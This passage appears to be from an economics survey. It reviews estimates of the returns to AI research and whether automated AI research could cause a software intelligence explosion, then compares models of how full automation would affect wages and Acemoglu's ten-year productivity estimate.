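Economists use r to denote the returns to research effort. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, r is 1 if efficiency doubles each time effort doubles, and 2 if efficiency quadruples.

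The table compares two companies with λ at 0.6. In both, the first doubling of S after automation takes a year.

| | φ = 0.5, r = 1.2 | φ = 0.25, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | × 1.07 | × 0.90 |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 2 times the initial rate | 0.35 times the initial rate |
| Time for three doublings | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
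| Long run | infinite after 15 years | slower and slower growth |

The two companies' progress looks much the same for the first few years, as it did for the earlier economies just above and below φ = 1.

### Estimates from past software research

Most estimates of r come from fields where people did the research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the equation to several of these fields. Their best data concern Stockfish, a free chess program updated frequently since 2013. For each new version, they calculated how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain in playing strength, which gave them 255 data points on efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Stockfish's testing platform. The best fit gives λ = 0.39 and 1 − φ = 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If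 AI research behaved like this, each doubling of efficiency would reduce the growth rate by about 6%.

For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of researchers publishing on the subject. They started from a very wide range of values, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it on that single observation.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
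|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

(The chess interval follows from the standard error if the errors are normally distributed. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true.)

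Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it has the weakest basis. Erdil and his co-authors assumed that SAT software doubles in efficiency every two years. They based this figure on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Some of the efficiency measures don't fit the theory either. The model needs a measure of how efficiently chips *run* AI researchers, but the computer vision figure is about training models, and the reinforcement learning figure is about how much experience a model needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the research group where the three authors worked, puts the most weight on the chess evidence. It calls returns above 1 very plausible but concludes that the data are not strong evidence for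 a singularity from software alone.

Even the chess estimate may be too favorable to an explosion. Its measure of research effort is the number of tests, and tests take computing time. On fixed hardware, AI could propose far more changes to Stockfish but not test many more of them, so research effort measured this way would not rise in line with S.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a more optimistic estimate. It builds on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Davidson drew heavily on the estimates of Erdil and his co-authors and argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence downward for limits on computing power and upward because AI researchers would become smarter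 as well as more numerous. They estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress would accelerate at first with a probability of about 60%.

That probability depends almost entirely on the two ends of the range. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1 (ln(3.6)/ln(9)). If the range started at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the probability would fall to 44%. One commenter on the LessWrong forum copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation of such guesses for evidence. Davidson and Houlden give a similar warning, calling their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" whose exact numbers nobody should trust.

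In their model, crossing the threshold also has a limited effect, because software can improve only so far. They subtract a constant from r at each doubling, so r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the ceiling is ten billion times the starting efficiency, progress would accelerate until software was about 46 times as efficient, then slow down.

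### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require computing power, or compute. The simple condition leaves this out. To include it, let effort depend on both the compute available for experiments and the amount of thinking, which economists call cognitive labor. Only cognitive labor increases when software improves. The outcome then depends on how well one can replace the other, which the elasticity of substitution σ measures. (The previous section used σ for a different quantity.)

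*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives three conditions for explosive growth in software. The last column of the table applies them to the company with λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, whose progress accelerates in the simple model. The weight of compute in research, ε, is two thirds here.

| Substitution between compute and labor | Condition for explosive growth | Long-run effect of each doubling on the growth rate |
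|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | × 1.07 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − ε)λ > 1 | × 0.81 |
| Hard (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | × 0.71 |

When AI researchers cannot easily substitute for experiments (σ below 1), a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Once effort is near that limit, growth explodes only if φ is above 1. But then a constant number of human researchers would also be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. So when σ is below 1, it hardly matters whether r is 0.8 or 1.4.

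They tried to measure σ from 27 observations of the choices four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) made between 2014 and 2024. The idea is that a company's response to prices shows how easily it can substitute one input for another. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, and the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, so they must have been using it in place of researchers. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

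Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, since informative experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than compute became cheaper. By this measure, companies shifted spending toward an input that was becoming more expensive relative to researchers, which suggests that they couldn't easily use more researchers instead. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers doesn't speed up research unless the number of experiments also increases.

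Data from the same companies and years therefore support either answer, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. They consider the data better for the first version, but note that controlling for the size of the largest models changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

The figures for research compute are also very rough. Whitfill and Wu assume that it equals one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may define experiments differently. Using the wrong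 ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the years. The version with near-frontier experiments is especially vulnerable to this error, because a constant ratio implies that the number of such experiments each company could run never changed.

Even the intermediate case, in which σ is 1, would prevent an explosion on the central estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The paper calculates r for language models from OpenAI's growth since late 2022, using annual growth, in logarithmic units, of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. With a weight of two thirds on compute, r is about 0.96. If compute then stops growing and σ is 1, only the remaining third of research effort responds to better software, and the effective r is about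 0.32. The same correction puts all the paper's central estimates below 1, including those based on counts of published papers, which had been above 1.

Much of this dispute depends on whether AI could learn more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict the behavior of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. The threshold does not change if that ratio stays constant. But AI researchers might keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller models, and then the number of useful experiments would grow even on fixed hardware. However, Epoch AI points out that software and hardware have historically improved at similar speeds. One explanation is that better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas, so software progress might slow down if hardware stopped improving.

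People can be a bottleneck too, as long as AI does only some of the research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that research capacity can reach with unlimited compute. If L is the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do, the limit is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, below 1, is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at one half, capacity can rise to 4 times that of the human researchers alone when AI does half the tasks, 100 times when it does 90%, and 10,000 times when it does 99%. So human bottlenecks cap the gains at any given level of automation, but the cap rises very quickly as the last tasks go.

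### Feedback from hardware and the wider economy

Holding hardware fixed makes the mathematics simple, but AI companies keep buying chips, and AI may help to design better ones. With several kinds of technology that each speed up research in the others, progress can accelerate as a whole even if it would slow down in each one alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the annual addition to software by 0.9% and the annual addition to hardware by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises them by 0.2% and 0.5%. Neither technology accelerates by itself, because 0.9 and 0.5 are below 1. Together they accelerate if the product of the cross effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls:

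0.2 × 0.3 > (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5)

The left side is 0.06 and the right side 0.05, so progress accelerates. (The γ condition has the same form, with ideas and capital as the two stocks.)

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to many research sectors and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, along with just 5% of tasks elsewhere, produces a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

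The threshold result is more robust than the six-year figure. Whatever the exact parameters, adding positive feedback from hardware and investment can only make an explosion easier, so an r slightly below 1 for software alone does not rule out an explosion. The six-year figure depends on the calibration and on how soon AI can do all of software research, since the simulation assumes full automation.

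### How much AI speeds up research at the laboratories

By 2026 AI was already doing a good deal of the work at AI companies, so economists could begin to look at the feedback loop directly. Cunningham and his co-authors wrote down a condition that does not require full automation. Progress in AI capabilities sustains its own acceleration if

(returns to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from extra software efficiency) > 1

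The first factor is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a model by the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

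The actual figure seems to be lower. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, its staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, estimates of the gain from AI were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between then and Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, which evaluates AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per point by the same arithmetic. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

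This conclusion is as sensitive to its inputs as the estimates from chess and computer vision. Estimates of software progress that cover everything a company does to improve its models run as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with the other numbers unchanged, doubles r and lowers the required gain to about 7% per point, and the fourfold figure would then put Anthropic above the threshold. But r could just as easily be too high. Cunningham and his co-authors calculate it by dividing one growth rate by another, and for Stockfish that method gave 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate of 0.83. If the method overstates r for AI by as much, the required gain would be over 40% per point.

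Research budgets offer another check. A company that spends its research budget sensibly will spend more on running AI researchers as they become more important. One more point then increases research effort by roughly the share of the budget spent on running AI, multiplied by the value of a point relative to extra copies of the AI. Older estimates put that relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. At the upper end, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI to reach 15% per point. At the lower end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting level, we can't tell how far OpenAI is from any threshold.

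Other evidence supports this. Anthropic reported that the code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In its comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for the company's 2025 models. However, more code does not necessarily mean more progress, and research depends on more than thinking. If experiments are the bottleneck, a fourfold increase in engineers' speed will make models improve less than four times as fast.

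An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part infinitely efficient, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at research whose results are easy to check. For the same reason, AI might improve rapidly at optimizing software but much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

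### Whether r is measurable

The best argument for measuring r is that doing so requires little. In US data on researchers and productivity, the two series rise together so closely that 66 annual observations contain about as much information on λ and φ separately as three independent ones would. Erdil and his co-authors could still estimate the ratio of the two parameters fairly precisely, at about 0.25, once they assumed that research has some positive effect. Economists also don't need to understand how AI does research to observe how much faster research goes when the AI improves. AI companies already have records of their spending, staff and experiments. They could also run trials, as Ho and Whitfill propose, by giving randomly chosen teams more or less compute and measuring how much they discover.

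The assumption that research has a positive effect is hard to confirm. Erdil and his co-authors could not statistically rule out an effect of zero in the US data. In AI, nobody observes software efficiency directly, so researchers usually infer it from the progress that compute doesn't explain. If new algorithms work only in large training runs, researchers who use this method will credit software with gains that would disappear on fixed hardware. Research effort is also hard to define, because companies use ideas from universities and from one another. And companies may hire more researchers when a field looks promising, so the field's promise, rather than the hiring, could explain some of the later progress.

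Like the estimates of φ for the whole economy, estimates of r are limited because they come from research that people did or directed. Full automation could multiply the number of researchers many times over within months, and the new researchers would have different abilities from people. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation then predicts almost instant progress, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come one after another. Economists can realistically hope only to measure how strong the loop is now and to repeat the measurement as AI takes over more of the work.

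As long as estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the condition can't settle whether progress will accelerate, but it can still show which disagreements matter. Someone who believes that experiments are indispensable has to argue about compute rather than r, while someone who expects hardware to keep growing doesn't need r to exceed 1 to expect acceleration. The condition also shows which figures would be useful for companies to publish, above all the share of their research spending that goes to running AI.

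For the first year or two after automation, the size of the initial jump in speed may matter more than whether r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. At the recent pace, ten doublings of software efficiency would take six years. After an eightfold jump, they would take about six and a half months if r is 1.2 and sixteen months if r is 0.8, ignoring any ceiling on software efficiency.

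## Whether wages rise or fall under full automation

Dates for explosive growth depend on parameters that economists can barely measure, but for wages, economists disagree even about the direction of the effect. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, write that economic theory points to a collapse in wages once machines do all the work, possibly to below what a person needs to survive. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that theory alone establishes only that output rises and labor's share of it falls. Total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share, so they could rise or fall.

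### One machine for every worker

The simplest model of machines that replace people is

Y = K^α · (L + M)^(1−α)

Here M is the number of machines that can each do the work of one person, and K is all other capital, such as buildings and tools. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output:

w = (1 − α) · (K / (L + M))^α

The wage depends only on capital per worker, with machines counted as workers. If α is one third and M rises from zero to L while K stays fixed, capital per worker halves and the wage falls by about 21%. If K doubles over the same period, the wage is unchanged, and if K triples, it rises by about 14%. Labor's share of income is (1 − α) · L/(L + M), which falls from two thirds to one third whatever happens to K.

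How long the recovery takes depends on saving. Suppose capital wears out at 5% a year, people save a constant share of output, and K was at its long-run level when the machines arrived. The wage then takes 19 years to recover half of its fall and 88 years to come within 1% of its old level. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) found the same pattern in a richer model, in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their benchmark case, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, though this can take generations.

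This recovery requires M to stay constant. In Trammell's example, people build robots out of the same savings as everything else. If a robot costs as much as D units of ordinary equipment, investors buy robots until the two kinds of capital earn the same return, which happens when equipment per worker (counting robots as workers) equals αD/(1 − α). With α at one third, that is D/2. From then on, new savings add robots and equipment in a fixed proportion, and the wage stays constant however much capital people accumulate. If workers had more equipment than D/2 before robots became available, the wage falls and never recovers. If they had less, nobody builds robots until equipment per worker has grown to D/2, and the wage rises until then. Only the cost of a robot relative to other equipment matters. Halving that relative cost lowers the wage by 21%, but a technology that makes all capital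 cheaper to the same degree doesn't lower the wage.

More saving may even lower wages. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives conditions under which a larger capital stock reduces them by leading firms to automate more.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

In these examples a machine replaces a whole worker. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modeled a more gradual path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they mostly interpret as the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do all tasks up to a certain complexity, and that limit rises exponentially. As in the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

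Automation first raises wages and then lowers them if capital stays fixed. At first the economy gains a lot by using plentiful capital in place of scarce labor. But automation also crowds workers into fewer and fewer tasks, and eventually this effect is stronger. Workers lose their advantage over machines entirely when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Past this point, some people work at tasks that machines also do. Output becomes A(K + L), and a worker and a unit of capital each earn A.

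With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 91% of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example with σ = 0.2, the wage rises almost sevenfold until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then falls 85% by the time they can do 91%. Extrapolating from the first 83% would wrongly predict that the wage keeps rising.

But capital grows as people save, which raises the threshold. Whether it grows fast enough to keep workers scarce as automation advances depends on which tasks are left. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines reach that limit at a finite date. The wage then drops to A no matter how much people save.

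If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain. Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very complex tasks. Machines then take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year. The thicker the tail and the slower the growth of computing power, the lower θ is. Let G be the growth rate of a fully automated economy. The long-run growth of wages is

- θ/(1 − σ), if θ is at most (1 − σ)G
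- (G − θ)/σ, if θ is between (1 − σ)G and G
- zero, after a collapse to A, if θ is above G

The first formula is the one Aghion, Jones and Jones found for an economy where automation is the only technical progress. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters, with σ at 0.5 and G at 18%.

| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labor share |
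|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% | 0 |
| 20% | 0, after a collapse | 0 |

Faster automation never raises the labor share. (Korinek and Suh wrote in March 2024 that labor's share rises to one in the middle range, but their wage formula implies that it falls to zero, since wages there grow more slowly than output.) Faster automation does speed up wage growth until machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and beyond that pace it slows wage growth. A government could therefore help workers by slowing automation to that pace, but in Korinek and Suh's simulation the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it otherwise would.

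### What the scenarios' numbers rest on

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
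| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

They present these under the heading "Numerical Illustration" and hope the scenarios will help people examine alternative futures. They took the two AGI dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes the scenarios and likewise uses them to show how much depends on task complexity and the speed of AI progress.

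The sizes of these changes are no more certain than their dates. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, a fall of 64%, while growth settles at 18% a year. Both figures depend heavily on A, the output of one unit of capital when machines do everything, which they set at 0.5. If A were 0.2 and the economy started with the same labor share and return on capital, wages would fall by only 12% and growth would settle at 3% a year. Wages would still fall because, in this model, workers always earn more than A when labor is scarcer than capital.

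Trammell disputes the level at which wages settle in Korinek and Suh's model. Their calculation is meant to keep everything about today's economy the same except that capital can fully replace labor. But there are many equally reasonable ways to hold the rest of a production function fixed, and they lead to arbitrarily different wages. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that nothing in particular justifies their choice.

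### Restrepo's limit on wages

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about wages from similar premises in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Output cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Bottleneck work may include energy production, logistics and science. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth. It may leave some supplementary work to people, because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

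Output then becomes a sum:

Y = A · (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

If all work is essential, each worker earns A, the value a unit of compute produces, times the compute needed to replace them. For example, if the compute that could replace a nurse would otherwise produce goods worth $60,000 a year, the nurse earns $60,000. People who do inessential work that nobody automates earn less than the value their replacement compute would produce, since a higher wage would make it worthwhile to automate their work. So a job that is never automated doesn't guarantee a rising wage.

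As compute grows and the value of human work doesn't, labor's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo gives no date for this, and one would be hard to defend given the wide range in his figures. He cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all existing computers and uses 10^15 to 10^18 for a human brain. With eight billion people, total computing capacity would have to double about 16 times at the low end of that range, or about 26 times at the high end, before the upper limit on labor's share fell below 10%.

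Restrepo also finds that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced things the old way and in the same amounts as before. In a competitive economy, no rearrangement can raise total output, so the wages they gave up by leaving the AGI economy must be at least as large as the value of what they produced in the zone. This holds for workers as a group, but individual occupations can still lose.

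The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by how fast new algorithms are discovered, a discovery can automate an occupation's work all at once. Total wages may then fall for a time, and workers' pay drops suddenly when machines can do the last task that only humans could do.

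### Why the two papers disagree about wages

After full automation, the two models have almost the same equation, which adds people and machines together. Both papers therefore find that output can grow without more workers, that labor's share of income tends to zero, and that a worker earns only what a machine replacement would cost. Wages then stop growing unless technology makes capital or compute more productive.

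Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse, while Restrepo finds that they end no lower than before. Much of this difference comes from the starting point. Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in an economy that has no compute. By that comparison, wages don't fall in Korinek and Suh's model either, because the wage is A both when machines do no tasks and when they do all of them. The wage is higher in between, when workers are scarce relative to capital. Korinek and Suh's simulations start in that middle stage, with machines already doing 61% of tasks, so wages collapse from that higher level.

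Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo. They reason that today's economy is already partly automated, and going from partial to full automation might not help workers even if going from no automation to full automation does. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power that workers no longer receive what they contribute to output.

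They also question the assumption of constant returns, under which doubling labor and compute doubles output. Materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if other inputs are scarce, because workers in the AGI-free zone would have to compete for them, but he argues that the sum of wages and the income from those inputs would still rise. Both points hold in the model with one machine per worker. When M rises from zero to L and K is fixed, wages fall by 21%, the income of the owners of other capital rises by 59%, and the total of the two rises by 6%. Whether a worker gains therefore depends on how much of that capital the worker owns.

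### When the sign turns on one unmeasured number

In a newer model, a small change can reverse whether wages rise or fall. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, simulated the US economy up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all tasks by then, still far from full automation. They assume that a higher return on capital attracts more capital. Their main assumption is an elasticity of 3, meaning that a 1% rise in the return increases the capital stock by 3%. The table shows the extreme scenario in 2030, with wages compared to a path without AI. On that path, labor's share would be 60%.

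| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The labor share falls in every row, but the wage effect changes sign somewhere between the first two. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured this elasticity. They say their scenarios "are not predictions" and assign them no probabilities.

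The bottom row corresponds to the long run in *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), which found that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. But an average can hide large differences between jobs. At an elasticity of 3, wages in the office and professional jobs that AI affects directly end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs end up 33.6% higher.

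### Scarce resources and better technology

Adding capital can't restore wages if something else is in fixed supply. Suppose land has a weight of 10% in production and stays fixed while workers, machines and other capital all double. The wage then falls by about 7%. If everything except land grows a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37%. Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource with the same weight to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and labor lost its scarcity after 25 years, even though complex tasks never ran out.

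Automated research has the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, they found that growth explodes under a version of the γ condition and that wages rise without limit alongside output, although labor's share still declines. They consider both effects plausible and leave combining them in one model to later work. In the land example, productivity would have to rise by about 7% with each doubling to keep wages level.

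Trammell's table shows how the effect on wages depends on two assumptions. One is how completely capital can replace labor. The other is whether doubling both capital and labor doubles output (constant returns), less than doubles it because other resources are scarce (decreasing returns), or more than doubles it because a larger economy can specialize more (increasing returns).

| | Capital replaces labor imperfectly | Capital replaces labor perfectly |
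|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Either | Wages fall |
| Constant returns | Wages rise | Either |
| Increasing returns | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Even these entries assume all capital is alike. If technology improves fully automatic factories faster than the tools people use, investors move capital from the tools to the factories, and wages can fall even where the table shows them rising.

Wages unambiguously fall in only one of the six cases. Barnett had this case in mind in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), and he commented under Trammell's post that the two of them had identified almost exactly the same conditions. Barnett finds it fairly plausible that those conditions will hold, while Trammell takes no position. *Life after work* therefore depends on a judgment about scarce resources as well as on economic theory. It expects most people to become much better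 off anyway, because they also have income from investments. Trammell similarly guesses that, even if wages stay high, most people will eventually live mainly on investment income or redistribution.

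## Acemoglu's ten-year productivity estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, circulated as a working paper in 2024 and published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by a total of about 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Adjusting for tasks that are hard for AI lowers the ten-year total to about 0.55%.

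Acemoglu's estimate is a point forecast because he believes its inputs as well as its arithmetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected total factor productivity (TFP) to rise by about 0.55%. He expected AI to profitably automate about 5% of tasks and GDP to rise by 1% to 1.5%. GDP rises by more than TFP because people invest part of the extra output, as in Zeira's model.

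### Hulten's theorem

The estimate applies a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Divide the economy's work into tasks, and let s be the share of GDP that goes to a given task. For small changes,

% change in TFP = sum over all tasks of s × (% fall in the task's cost)

Suppose a task takes up 5% of the economy's resources and becomes 1% cheaper. Producing the same output as before now takes 0.05% fewer resources, and putting those back to work raises output by 0.05%. People will also rearrange production, for instance by using more of the cheaper task. But in an efficient economy they have already made every small rearrangement that pays, so another one adds almost nothing. An economist who uses the theorem therefore doesn't need to know φ, the elasticity of substitution or anything else about the production function. Two numbers are enough:

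TFP gain = (GDP share of affected tasks) × (average cost saving in those tasks)

The rearrangement matters when the savings are large. The table compares the formula's results with exact ones for tasks that make up 4.6% of GDP, Acemoglu's figure. It does so for three elasticities of substitution between those tasks and all others.

| Cost saving in the affected tasks | Formula | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
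|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 0.70% | 0.74% | 0.77% | 0.83% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 11% | 41% |

In the top row, which uses Acemoglu's cost saving, the formula's estimate is slightly too low whatever the elasticity. In the bottom row, the estimate can be too low by a factor of ten, and the correct answer depends mainly on the elasticity, which the theorem was supposed to let us ignore.

### Where Acemoglu's inputs come from

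Acemoglu splits each of the two numbers into two more, which gives four inputs:

19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% = 0.70%

The 19.9% is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI. It is based on a 2023 study in which Eloundou and colleagues classified tasks by how much of the work AI could do.

Firms won't automate every exposed task, because AI may cost more than the worker. Acemoglu takes the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated that US firms would gain from using AI in only 23% of vision tasks at current costs. Multiplying the exposed tasks' share of GDP by 23% gives the 4.6% in the table.

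The 27% is the saving in labor costs. It is the average of two results from 2023, a 40% gain for professionals who did writing tasks with ChatGPT and a 14% gain for customer service agents with an AI assistant. Finally, labor makes up about 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, and the formula assumes that AI saves nothing on the rest, such as offices and equipment. The last two figures together give a cost saving of 15.4%. (In an article that Fortune (2024) carried, Acemoglu used a saving of about 14%, which brings the ten-year total to 0.66%.)

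The adjustment for hard tasks lowers the third input. Both studies behind the 27% looked at tasks with a clear goal and little context, like writing a press release or answering a customer's question. Acemoglu argues that such tasks are unrepresentative of the economy and that AI will save less on harder ones because it is not yet good at them. The total falls to 0.55% if the average cost saving drops from 15.4% to 12%. That happens, for example, if 29% of the affected tasks are hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on them as on the others.

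Experimental evidence supports the direction of this adjustment. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants, those with access to GPT-4 worked 25% faster on tasks within the model's abilities. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI. The size of the adjustment is much harder to defend, because what counts as a hard task changes with every new model.

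### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion, one of the economists behind the γ condition, reached a figure ten times as high with the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used

60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8%

over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The higher exposure accounts for about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, the higher profitability for a third and the higher savings for the rest.

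Aghion and Bunel's best-supported change is to the 23% share of exposed tasks that are cost-effective to automate. They point out that this figure assumes AI won't get any cheaper for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves calculated how the share would rise as costs fall. If costs fall by 22% a year, which matches one estimate of the trend in computing costs, about half of the exposed tasks are cost-effective to automate after ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, about 80% are. Raising the share from 23% to 50% and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs increases the total from 0.7% to 1.5%. Aghion and Bunel also object that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI, which covers a much wider range of work.

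The 60% figure for exposure is weaker. It comes from a study of the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks that make them up. It is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. Their savings estimate includes an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with AI. Acemoglu had left it out because the task, a single programming exercise, was so narrow.

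The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, kept the 23% but doubled the exposure to 40%. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, attributes the difference to interpretation. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five categories and given each a score to make comparisons easier.

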